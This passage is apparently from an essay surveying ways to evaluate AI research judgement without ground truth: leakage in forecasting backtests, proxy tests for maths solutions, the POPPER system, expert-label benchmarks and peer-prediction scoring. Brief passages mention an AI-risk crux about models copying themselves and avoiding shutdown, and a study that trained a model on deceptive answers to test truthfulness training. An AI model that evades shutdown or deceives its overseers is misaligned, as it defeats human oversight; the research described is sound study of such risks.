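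Search engines are a bigger problem. They let researchers exclude pages published after a certain date, but websites often update a page without changing its date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audits these filters on about 390 resolved questions each for Google and DuckDuckGo and concludes that they are not good enough for a credible backtest. *ForecastGym* (2026) reports leaks from all the search services it tested. One of them, Exa, let through every undated result, and these made up 61% of the total. With filtered results from Exa, Google's Gemini model had a Brier score of 0.080, far better than any model or the betting market achieved with evidence collected at the time.

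Search results can reveal later events even when every page is accurately dated. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to the period before December 2018, and pages about the city's Institute of Virology were prominent. The institute became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the search engine was ranking old pages by what people now find important.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) compares forecasts made with and without date-filtered search. Search raised the accuracy of three models by 0.3 to 4.9 percentage points but multiplied measured leakage by 2.5 to 4.7. The safest approach is to search a fixed archive. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of the news and excluded articles from the last month before each question resolved. Ye and colleagues also used dated news archives. Afifi and colleagues searched the live web through three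 filters, the last of which was another language model. Their scores were so close to 0.25 that little leaked information can have got through.

Finding out what a model remembers from training is harder. Developers publish a cutoff date for the training data, but Paleka and colleagues found signs that a model may know about events some months later, so they suggest leaving a gap after the cutoff. Many researchers compare a model's scores on questions from before and after the cutoff, and take better scores on the earlier ones as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison doesn't work. They gave five leading models questions that had all resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, because a model knows more about the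 period just before its cutoff and that knowledge becomes less useful as time passes.

A slight memory of the outcome can spoil a test. Suppose a model would have given a probability of 0.4 to an event that did happen, but something in its training data pulls the forecast halfway towards the true outcome, to 0.7. The Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three quarters of the possible improvement. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in the model's errors at the training cutoff, or comparing the model with one whose training data can't include the outcomes.

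*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes searching a model's reasoning for facts from after the forecast date, but warns that finding none can't rule out a memorised outcome. For example, a model could remember who won an election and still write a sensible argument about the polls.

### Solving the problem next door

In research mathematics, there is usually no later event that would show whether a solution is correct. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) test a proposed solution by seeing whether it helps a model solve similar problems with known answers. They expect a correct solution to contain a method that also works on those problems, and a wrong one to help less.

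The researchers show a model the hard problem and a candidate solution, C, then ask it to solve the neighbouring problems. If there are n of these and the model makes T attempts at each, the Consequence-Based Utility of the candidate is

U(C) = (1/(nT)) × Σ v

where the sum covers all nT attempts, and v is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one. The score is therefore the share of attempts that succeed with the candidate as a guide.

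One of their problems is about Coxeter groups, which describe symmetries built from reflections. The task is to square a particular element of an algebra attached to the group of type D8 and add up the coefficients of the result. The element behaves like the number 1, so squaring it changes nothing, and the answer is the number of terms in it. There is one term for each of the group's "left cells", which gives 11,504. A wrong solution followed the same argument but confused the left cells with another set of objects and got 170. A neighbouring problem poses the same question for the group of type E7. A model that copied the mistake would count the wrong objects there too, and this time the researchers would know that the answer was wrong.

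Son and colleagues tested the method on 70 original problems by university mathematicians. For each problem they collected one solution by the mathematician and nine by language models, five of them wrong. They compared the method with model judges that read each solution and scored it from 1 to 10, and allowed both methods 64 attempts per solution. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the top-ranked solution was correct 67.2% of the time, compared with 76.3% when the same model attempted the neighbouring problems instead. The other three models also ranked a correct solution first more often with the method, although one of them, Qwen3-235B, placed fewer of the correct solutions in its top five.

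The largest difference was on solutions written by people. When GPT-OSS-120B acted as a judge, it ranked the mathematician's solution above the average wrong one for only 48.6% of the problems, compared with 82.9% when it used the neighbouring problems. Mathematicians often write tersely, and the judges may have given higher scores to longer and more conventional solutions. Son and colleagues also examined 112 wrong solutions that the judge had rated highly but that scored badly on the neighbouring problems. Of these, 80 skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument.

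The score measures how useful a solution is to another model, and a useful solution can still be wrong. A solution with the right method and a slip in the last line might help just as much as a correct one. A solution to the D8 problem that had a computer count everything could be correct and offer no help with E7. In the experiments, Qwen3-235B scored correct model-written solutions above average only 52% of the time with this method, compared with 90% when it acted as a judge. But with this method it was also much less likely to score a wrong solution above average.

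The neighbouring problems also have to be the right difficulty. If they are too easy, the model solves them no matter which solution it has seen, and if they are too hard, it always fails. On a set of easier competition problems, the judge chose a correct solution 93.5% of the time, while the new method did so only 85.6% of the time.

Son and colleagues paid experts to write the neighbouring problems for the main test, at about $600 for each set of problems and solutions. In a further experiment, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the neighbouring problems, and the researchers kept only those for which three models agreed on the answer. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, then chose the correct solution 72.1% of the time, compared with 45.0% as a judge. This result is promising, but it is much weaker evidence than the main test because a language model also decided which candidate solutions counted as correct.

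### Experiments that could prove a claim wrong

A scientist can run an experiment instead of waiting for events that would test a prediction. In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built POPPER, a system that does this for hypotheses written in ordinary language. They named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should test their theories by trying to refute them. The system, however, tries to refute the null hypothesis, the claim that the proposed effect does not exist.

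One of their hypotheses is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use to signal to one another. No single dataset can settle this, so a language model proposes a narrower, testable sub-hypothesis, for example that ZAP70 tends to be active in the same tissues as other genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. A second model checks that the test is relevant, and a third writes and runs the analysis. This gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

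If POPPER repeated this until one test succeeded, it would often get a false positive. With a 10% chance of a false positive on each test, five independent tests would produce at least one 41% of the time. POPPER instead converts each p-value into an e-value, a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The formula is e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The published figures imply that κ is 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p.

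POPPER multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the false-positive rate the user will tolerate. For α = 0.1, the threshold is 10. Suppose the first test gives p = 0.04 and the second p = 0.01. The e-values are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and 0.5/0.1 = 5, and their product is 12.5, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis. If the second p-value had been 1, the product would have been 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, and POPPER would have run another test.

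The guarantee is easier to understand as gambling. A gambler starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets all their money against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, no bet favors the gambler, so the chance of ever reaching ten dollars is at most one in ten. This holds however many bets there are and whenever the gambler decides to stop. The drawback is that individual tests count for less. A single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 to reach the ten-dollar threshold on its own.

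The table shows the four tests for ZAP70. The third failed to run, and the published total fits only if that test was counted as an e-value of 0.5.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Is ZAP70 active in the same tissues as genes in the pathway? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do inherited variants that alter ZAP70 activity also alter the pathway? | none | 0.5 | 1.33 |
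| Do people with rare ZAP70 variants differ in related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their datasets to remove the relationships in them. With α set at 0.1, POPPER accepted 8.2% to 10.3% of the hypotheses on the shuffled data and 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses on the real data. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, had false-positive rates of 17% to 31% in the same system. Nine specialists in biology and statistics did about as well as POPPER on a set of hypotheses about interleukin-2, but took nearly ten times as long.

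The guarantee depends on three assumptions. Each e-value must be valid given everything the system has already seen, so the model that designs the tests sees only the names and descriptions of the datasets. The decision to stop can depend only on the results so far. If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual test must also be true.

The last assumption is the weakest, because only a language model checks it. When Huang and colleagues removed the relevance check, the false-positive rate on the two sets of biological hypotheses rose to 34% and 30%. Three of the researchers rated 90 of the proposed tests by hand and judged that the main hypothesis strongly implied 77% of them, whereas the checker had passed 85%. Model quality also matters, since POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2 when it used Claude Haiku 3.5, a weaker model.

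The ZAP70 example seems to break the assumption. T cells, a type of immune cell, use both ZAP70 and many of the genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. A tissue with more T cells would therefore show more activity in both, even if ZAP70 had no effect on interleukin-2. This means the second test could succeed even when the main null hypothesis is true. Without that test, the final product would have been about 5.8, too low to accept the hypothesis. The experiment with shuffled data could not have revealed this kind of mistake, because shuffling the columns also removes correlations due to a shared cause.

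## Using experts and their disagreements

Experts can catch bad inferences that pass an automatic check. An immunologist who read POPPER's tests of ZAP70, for example, would probably have noticed that T cells could explain the second result. On some questions, expert judgement is also the best evidence a developer has. One such question is whether the laboratory should study how models store facts or build better tests of honesty, which nobody can fully settle even in hindsight. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) argue in *TASTE* that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify.

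The pattern of experts' disagreements helps show where their judgement is reliable. Suppose two researchers each pick the better of two proposals 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 64% of the pairs and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. A developer who keeps only the pairs on which they agree gets more accurate labels than either researcher would give alone, without needing to know any correct answers. The calculation fails if the researchers share a misconception, as the physicists of 1880 did.

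### From ratings to labels

TASTE is a benchmark, or standard test, of whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. To build it, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. They then recruited ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. The procedure had four steps:

1. Four researchers separately read the three proposals for a question. Each of them scores every proposal from 1 to 5 and reports weak, medium or strong confidence.
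2. The four researchers split into two pairs, and each pair discusses its disagreements.
3. Each researcher revises the scores and the confidence rating.
4. A researcher's preference between two proposals becomes a gold label if the researcher is strongly confident about both and scores them at least two points apart.

To see whether these steps helped, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Before the discussion, they agreed 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Among strongly confident judgements after the discussion, agreement was 68%, the same as for the two researchers in the example above. Requiring a gap of two points raised agreement to 83% but left only 18 comparisons.

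The discussion did not increase agreement across all levels of confidence, which was 53% before it and 49% after. Agreement rose only among strongly confident judgements, from 59% to 68%. Perhaps talking to a colleague helped researchers recognise which of their opinions were well founded, even if it didn't improve their opinions on average. Only 76 comparisons before the discussion and 65 after it were strongly confident, so the increase could also be due to chance.

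Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. A language model sorted the transcripts, so the shares in the table are approximate. The last column lists what might settle each kind of disagreement.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
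| It was unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% | A clearer question |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% | A reference |
| They had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% | An experiment |
| They gave different weights to importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | Probably no experiment |
| Other reasons | 19% | |

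More than a third of the disagreements came from misreadings, unclear writing or missing information. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, so some of these problems might disappear with more time.

### What the 77% means

The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. They couldn't measure this directly for most pairs, because the two proposals usually answered different questions and often no outside researcher had rated both. For each proposal, they randomly picked one score from those given by researchers who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label. They counted a pair as agreement if the preferred proposal also got the higher score, and excluded seven pairs that tied.

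Baig and colleagues also report a more common measure, which uses only outside researchers who scored both proposals in a pair. It gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. They think the 77% is slightly too low because people use a five-point scale differently. But they justify their filters by how those filters affect agreement in the same ratings that produced the 77%, which may make that figure too high.

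The best of the 19 models they tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the labelled proposal 60% of the time. This is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% about half the time. Seven models scored below 50%, and the lowest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 41%. Sarah Wang found in a November 2026 rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

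A model can score below chance if it consistently favors proposals for something that the researchers ignored. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. The instructions told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models' explanations suggest that they often judged by this anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. The models also judged alone, whereas the researchers discussed the proposals before giving their final scores.

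### What the filters remove

The confidence and score filters left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues therefore capped each proposal at ten pairs, which reduced the benchmark to 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. When they removed the surplus pairs at random instead of by a fixed rule, the estimated agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and four supplied none. The labels therefore mainly reflect the opinions of three people who were often confident, although the others helped check them.

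The filters also remove close decisions, which are the ones a laboratory most needs help with. A laboratory is likely to be choosing among several good proposals, but a pair that scored 4 and 5 can't enter the benchmark. A model that did well on TASTE would have shown that it could recognise a clear winner, but it might still be useless for choosing between two good proposals.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) filters for agreement more directly. The researchers started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers score each paper for soundness. They dropped papers whose reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence, and papers with middling scores. They then removed the results from the remaining papers, leaving a hypothesis and a plan of experiments, and checked these extracts against the originals. This produced 1,099 proposals, 641 labelled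 sound and 458 unsound. The benchmark therefore excludes papers that divided reviewers, which may include some of the most original ones.

Twelve models judged whether each proposal's planned experiments could properly test its hypothesis. On average they approved 91.8% of the sound proposals, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. Approval fell to 19.9% for unsound proposals and 36.2% for sound ones. The difference between the two approval rates was about 18 percentage points with the first prompt and 16 with the second, so the stricter prompt mostly made the models reject more proposals of both kinds. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. But Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished sound from unsound proposals better with the stricter prompt.

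The models could recognise gross errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%. It struggled more with the subtler faults that reviewers find in real submissions.

The conference reviewers had the advantage of knowing the results, so Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. Each proposal went to one researcher. The published percentages imply that these experts agreed with the reviewers on 260 proposals, or 80%, compared with about 56% expected by chance. The experts rejected 50 of the 119 proposals that the reviewers had found sound, and approved only 17 of the 208 that the reviewers had found unsound. The models erred in the opposite direction, approving 64.8% of the proposals that the experts rejected.

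The reviewers may have approved some of those 50 designs only because they had seen them work. The experts may also have been too strict. We can't tell from these labels, because both sets are based on people's opinions of the designs.

### Ideas before and after the experiments

One way to test experts' judgment of an idea is to carry the idea out and ask experts again once the results are in. Si, Hashimoto and Yang did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) with 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by human researchers and 24 by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts had scored the written ideas in an earlier study. Si and colleagues then assigned each idea at random to a researcher, who spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

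| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness, before the experiments | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| Effectiveness, after the experiments | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall score, before | 4.60 | 5.38 |
| Overall score, after | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' lead in the first round was statistically significant. Their deficit in the second round was significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, but not if each idea does. Counting by idea is more cautious, since several reviews of one paper aren't independent evidence about AI ideas in general. The fall in scores is clearer, since effectiveness fell by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and 0.05 for the human ones, a difference that is significant even with one data point per idea.

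The experts who read the proposals often scored them as if the experiments would succeed. They seldom mentioned missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements or poor generalisation, which all became obvious once somebody had run the experiments. The early scores were only weakly correlated with the later ones. The AI ideas that had seemed more exciting on paper tended to seem less exciting afterwards.

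Six AI proposals had called for ratings by native speakers or other experts, but the researchers used automatic ratings instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six didn't change the main finding. The second round of scores was still a matter of opinion, though the reviewers now had experimental results to base it on.

### Predicting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used measured results instead of reviewers' opinions. They collected pairs of competing methods from published papers and labelled the method that did better on more of the paper's tests as the winner. Language models then had to pick the winner from descriptions of the two methods. Without special training, leading models of the time did no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given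 summaries of related papers picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

Wen and colleagues compared this system with human experts on 45 pairs about language models, with five experts for each pair. The system was right on 29 pairs (64.4%) and the majority of the experts on 22 (48.9%). Choosing the best expert for each topic after seeing the answers would have given 60%. The system led by only seven pairs, but the majority vote was no better than chance.

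Individual experts agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, which is barely more than if they had guessed. Each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people guessing at random would each agree with it 69% of the time on average. A developer who had measured this properly would have had good reason not to rely on the experts' votes. The experiment weakens the case for trusting experts more than the case for using their disagreement as a warning.

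However, the trained system doesn't help someone who wants a good rationale. Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before predicting, using examples of its own reasoning that had led to the right answer. This version scored 48.0% on that test, compared with 77.0% for the version trained on the labels alone.

To rule out leaked results, Wen and colleagues also tried their system on unpublished ideas from Si and colleagues' study, and it was right 63.6% of the time. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a similar test that OpenAI built for biology. The test uses 21 experimental results that academics have not yet made public, and the model estimates how likely each experiment is to support its hypothesis.

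More recent models can outperform experts when results decide the score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight research problems. Each participant designed experiments, a separate AI system carried them out, and the participant used the results to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human attempt with 2.3 times less computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Sherburn counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but the test supplies the problems, so it leaves out this part of the job, where there is no result to check.

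*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models choose research problems. It gives models the research literature up to 2025 and compares their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models fell well short of the research communities, both in the work they cited and in the ideas they proposed. But this scoring rewards a model for anticipating what researchers chose to do, and researchers sometimes follow fashions. An excellent proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 would get a poor score.

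### Discarding, recording or explaining a disagreement

TASTE and SoundnessBench discard many cases where experts are unsure or divided. That makes sense for a first test of whether a model can judge research at all, since a model that fails on the clear cases is unlikely to succeed on the others. But training on the remaining labels could make a model overconfident, because no example would have "experts are split" as the right response.

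A developer could instead use the spread of opinion as the label. If seven out of ten experts prefer the honesty project, the label is 0.7. A model trained with the Brier score on the individual votes would do best by reporting 0.7, just as a forecaster does best by reporting her real belief. The developer would then learn that the choice was disputed. These labels keep close decisions in the training data, and they also suit reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's answers.

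But 0.7 describes what experts think and may be a poor estimate of the chance that they are right. Measuring it also takes many experts. If expert opinion is evenly divided, a random group of four will be unanimous one time in eight and split three to one half of the time. The number also doesn't show why experts disagree. Three experts might reject a proposal because they know someone has already tried it, or because they misread it.

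Finding out requires the experts' reasons as well as their verdicts. The most useful reason is a crux, a fact that would change someone's mind. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about a project to train honest models, but both think its success depends mainly on whether honesty learned on simple questions carries over to harder ones.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that honesty carries over | 2/3 | 1/6 |
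| Chance of success if it does | 80% | 70% |
| Chance of success if it doesn't | 20% | 10% |
| Overall chance of success | 60% | 20% |

The experts' estimates are 40 percentage points apart. A small pilot experiment could show whether honesty carries over, and either result would bring them to within 10 points of each other. The laboratory would learn more from running the pilot than from averaging their estimates to 40%. It can also judge a rationale by whether it identifies the pilot as the thing to do. A list of ten considerations that doesn't show which ones matter would fail this test.

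In TASTE, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, so an experiment might have settled some of them. Another 21% came from researchers weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently. A pilot study wouldn't help if Ana and Ben agreed on what the project would achieve but disagreed on how much that was worth.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, looked for cruxes in a much larger dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something close to it. The concerned group, all specialists in the field, put the chance at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them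 forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12%.

The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the two groups by about 1 point on average. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

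A single experiment would remove three quarters of Ana and Ben's disagreement, while the best available question would remove about a twentieth of the disagreement about AI risk. The two groups had fairly similar expectations for the next few years and disagreed mainly about what would follow, which no question with an answer by 2030 could test directly. They were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

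## Scoring people and models on predicting one another

Several methods reward people or models for predicting one another's answers, which can be scored without knowing the right answer. For example, a forecasting tournament can't reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the reward. But the organiser can find out within days how well one forecaster predicted what the others would say, and reward that instead.

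Scoring people on how well they predict one another relies on what informed people have in common. Suppose a police officer questions two witnesses to a hit-and-run separately and offers each a reward if their descriptions of the car match. The witnesses can't confer, so each does best by naming the colour she saw, even if the officer doesn't know the colour. Experts who have studied the same evidence are in a similar position, so an honest and informed answer should help predict what other informed people will say.

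Rewarding people only for agreeing encourages them to guess the popular answer and withhold any extra knowledge. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 methods, describes a game in which two players label a picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species.

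### Answers that are more common than expected

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes the advantage of popular answers. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of respondents will choose each option. Respondents earn the logarithm of the ratio of their answer's actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares. If 30% choose one of two answers and the average prediction was 20%, everyone who chose it earns log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. Those who chose the other answer, which got 70% against a prediction of 80%, earn log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

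Honest answers get higher expected scores because people's own opinions are evidence about other people's. Suppose researchers believe that either 20% or 60% of their colleagues favour the honesty project, and that the two are equally likely. A researcher who favours it should raise the chance of the 60% case to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%, so she expects 50% support on average. An opponent likewise expects 33%. If support is really 60%, both groups have underestimated it, and the supporter thinks this case is more likely. Her expected score is 0.11 if she gives her real opinion and −0.19 if she gives the opposite one. The opponent also gets a higher expected score by being honest.

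The same comparison can identify a minority that is right. Most people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many people get this wrong, so they too predict many votes for Philadelphia. The correct answer therefore gets more votes than people predicted on average.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes a test in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The method heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and people whose pay depended on their scores made fewer such claims. But people know whether they recognise a name, so this tests honesty more than judgement. Lehmann finds the evidence for this family of methods sparse and weak, and doesn't yet recommend using them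 in science, policy or business. Most are so complex that respondents can't see how their answers affect their rewards, which makes the incentives unlikely to work. The Bayesian truth serum also scores only the chosen answer and the predictions, not the rationale.

### Predicting the other team

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with excellent records and dividing them into two independent groups. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast comes to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to look for the truth, her best guess at their median should be her best guess at the truth.

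How much effort a forecaster makes depends on what she expects of the others. Suppose three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. With no effort they would say 0, after a quick search 100 million, and after serious modelling 500 million. Agreement on any of these numbers is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing her answer alone. If the others know that one forecaster always does the modelling, they have to do it too in order to win, and 500 million is the only equilibrium left. Karger and colleagues assume here that everyone who does the modelling expects it to lead the others to the same number.

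Reciprocal scoring can also discourage a forecaster from using information that the other group lacks, such as an article in a language few people read. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. But one person's discovery doesn't move the team's median forecast unless she persuades many of her teammates. To discourage laziness, Karger and colleagues suggest extra prizes for rationales, graded by outside judges, but the main score depends only on the forecast.

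They tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the price of oil and the temperature in New York. The Brier group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes. The reciprocal group competed to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament. The control group's prizes went to people drawn at random. The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, where lower is better.

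| Group | People | Error of the best guess | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The reciprocal group did clearly better than the control group. Its best guesses were about as accurate as the Brier group's, but it did slightly worse when the comparison also included people's estimates of how high or low the quantity might be.

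These are good results, but the experiment didn't test the riskiest part of the method, which is whether two groups scored only on predicting each other would stay close to the truth. The superforecasters were competing to predict real outcomes, not the reciprocal group's answers. Lehmann points out that this differs from dividing people into groups that predict each other, and that participants may have treated the superforecasters' views as a close substitute for the truth.

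A second study did have two teams predict each other. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes hadn't.

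The teams may have agreed because they were right, or because they had read the same research. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* notes that forecasters could match the best published study by finding it and repeating its results. Nobody can check the estimates for policies that the government never adopted, but the forecasters also predicted how many people would die if policy didn't change suddenly. Their median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 deaths in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

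### Scoring an explanation by its effect on readers

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring for explanations too. One team would predict how insightful another team would find an explanation, and would learn within days how accurate it was. This would reward a team for knowing what its peers find insightful, which might be quite different from what is sound.

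They also propose a tournament in which teams exchange explanations and earn points when the readers' forecasts improve. If a reader's probability is p before reading and p′ afterwards, and the outcome y is 1 or 0, the explanation earns

(p − y)² − (p′ − y)²

averaged over all readers. An explanation that moves a reader from 0.4 to 0.6 earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 if the event happens, and loses 0.20 if it doesn't. A persuasive explanation that misleads its readers therefore loses points.

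This scores the rationale, but for usefulness rather than soundness. The invented ferry captain who never sails in bad weather would earn points if he persuaded passengers that the ferry would stay in port and it did. The formula also needs an outcome, so for estimates of policies that nobody adopts, Karger and colleagues use agreement between teams instead, which they acknowledge may reflect shared misconceptions.

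### Using a small model to make the predictions

People can predict a number or a multiple-choice answer, but they can hardly predict the exact words of an essay. A language model can assign a probability to any text. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) uses these probabilities to extend peer prediction, which scores people's reports against one another, to written reviews. The paper's guarantees require the model's probabilities to be close to the real ones, which it calls a strong assumption.

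Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to the answers of AI models:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. One participant is the source and another is the target.
3. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer, first without the source's answer and then with it. The expert also sees their answers to three earlier questions, from which it can learn how the two participants tend to respond.
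4. The source's score is log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).
5. The participants change roles until each has been the source for every other, and each one's final score is its average as a source.

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the source scores log 0.8 − log 0.5 = 0.47. If the probability stays at 0.5, the source scores 0, and if it falls to 0.3, the source scores −0.51.

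The expert only has to recognise that one answer makes another more likely, so it doesn't need to know the right answer. Qiu and colleagues argue that this method favours better-informed participants, because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who made the mistake can't use it to predict the correct solution.

Unlike the Bayesian truth serum, this method scores the rationale as well as the answer. Responses in the experiments typically contained 300 to 1,000 words, most of them reasoning, so the reasoning dominated the score. But the score measures how well one text predicts others, so a bad argument or a turn of phrase could score well if the other participants tended to use it too.

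### What the theorems prove

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that before they see any answers they agree on how likely each combination of answers is. Honesty is then an equilibrium, so no participant can raise its expected score by lying if everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The proof uses the fact that a source's expected score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which is how much one answer reveals about the other. Changing an answer or leaving something out can't increase this amount.

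Participants can score equally well in other equilibria, though. If they all swapped yes and no, and the expert allowed for it, each participant's answers would be just as useful for predicting the others'. The theorem also defines honesty as reporting one's own answer, whether or not it is true. Physicists in 1880 could have honestly described the luminiferous aether, which does not exist, and earned high scores for predicting one another.

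Models trained on different data won't have exactly the same prior, so the second theorem doesn't assume a shared prior. It requires that the priors come from the same population and differ by a limited amount. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that a participant can gain only a little by lying.

If a question has four options and nobody ever gives any of them less than a 1% chance, the worst-case formula requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts for us to be 95% sure that lying gains at most 0.1 points per round. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish that. The training experiment used four participants and one expert.

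### Training and testing with weak experts

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to undo the damage without gold labels. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from 85 subjects. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers, and the researchers trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones.

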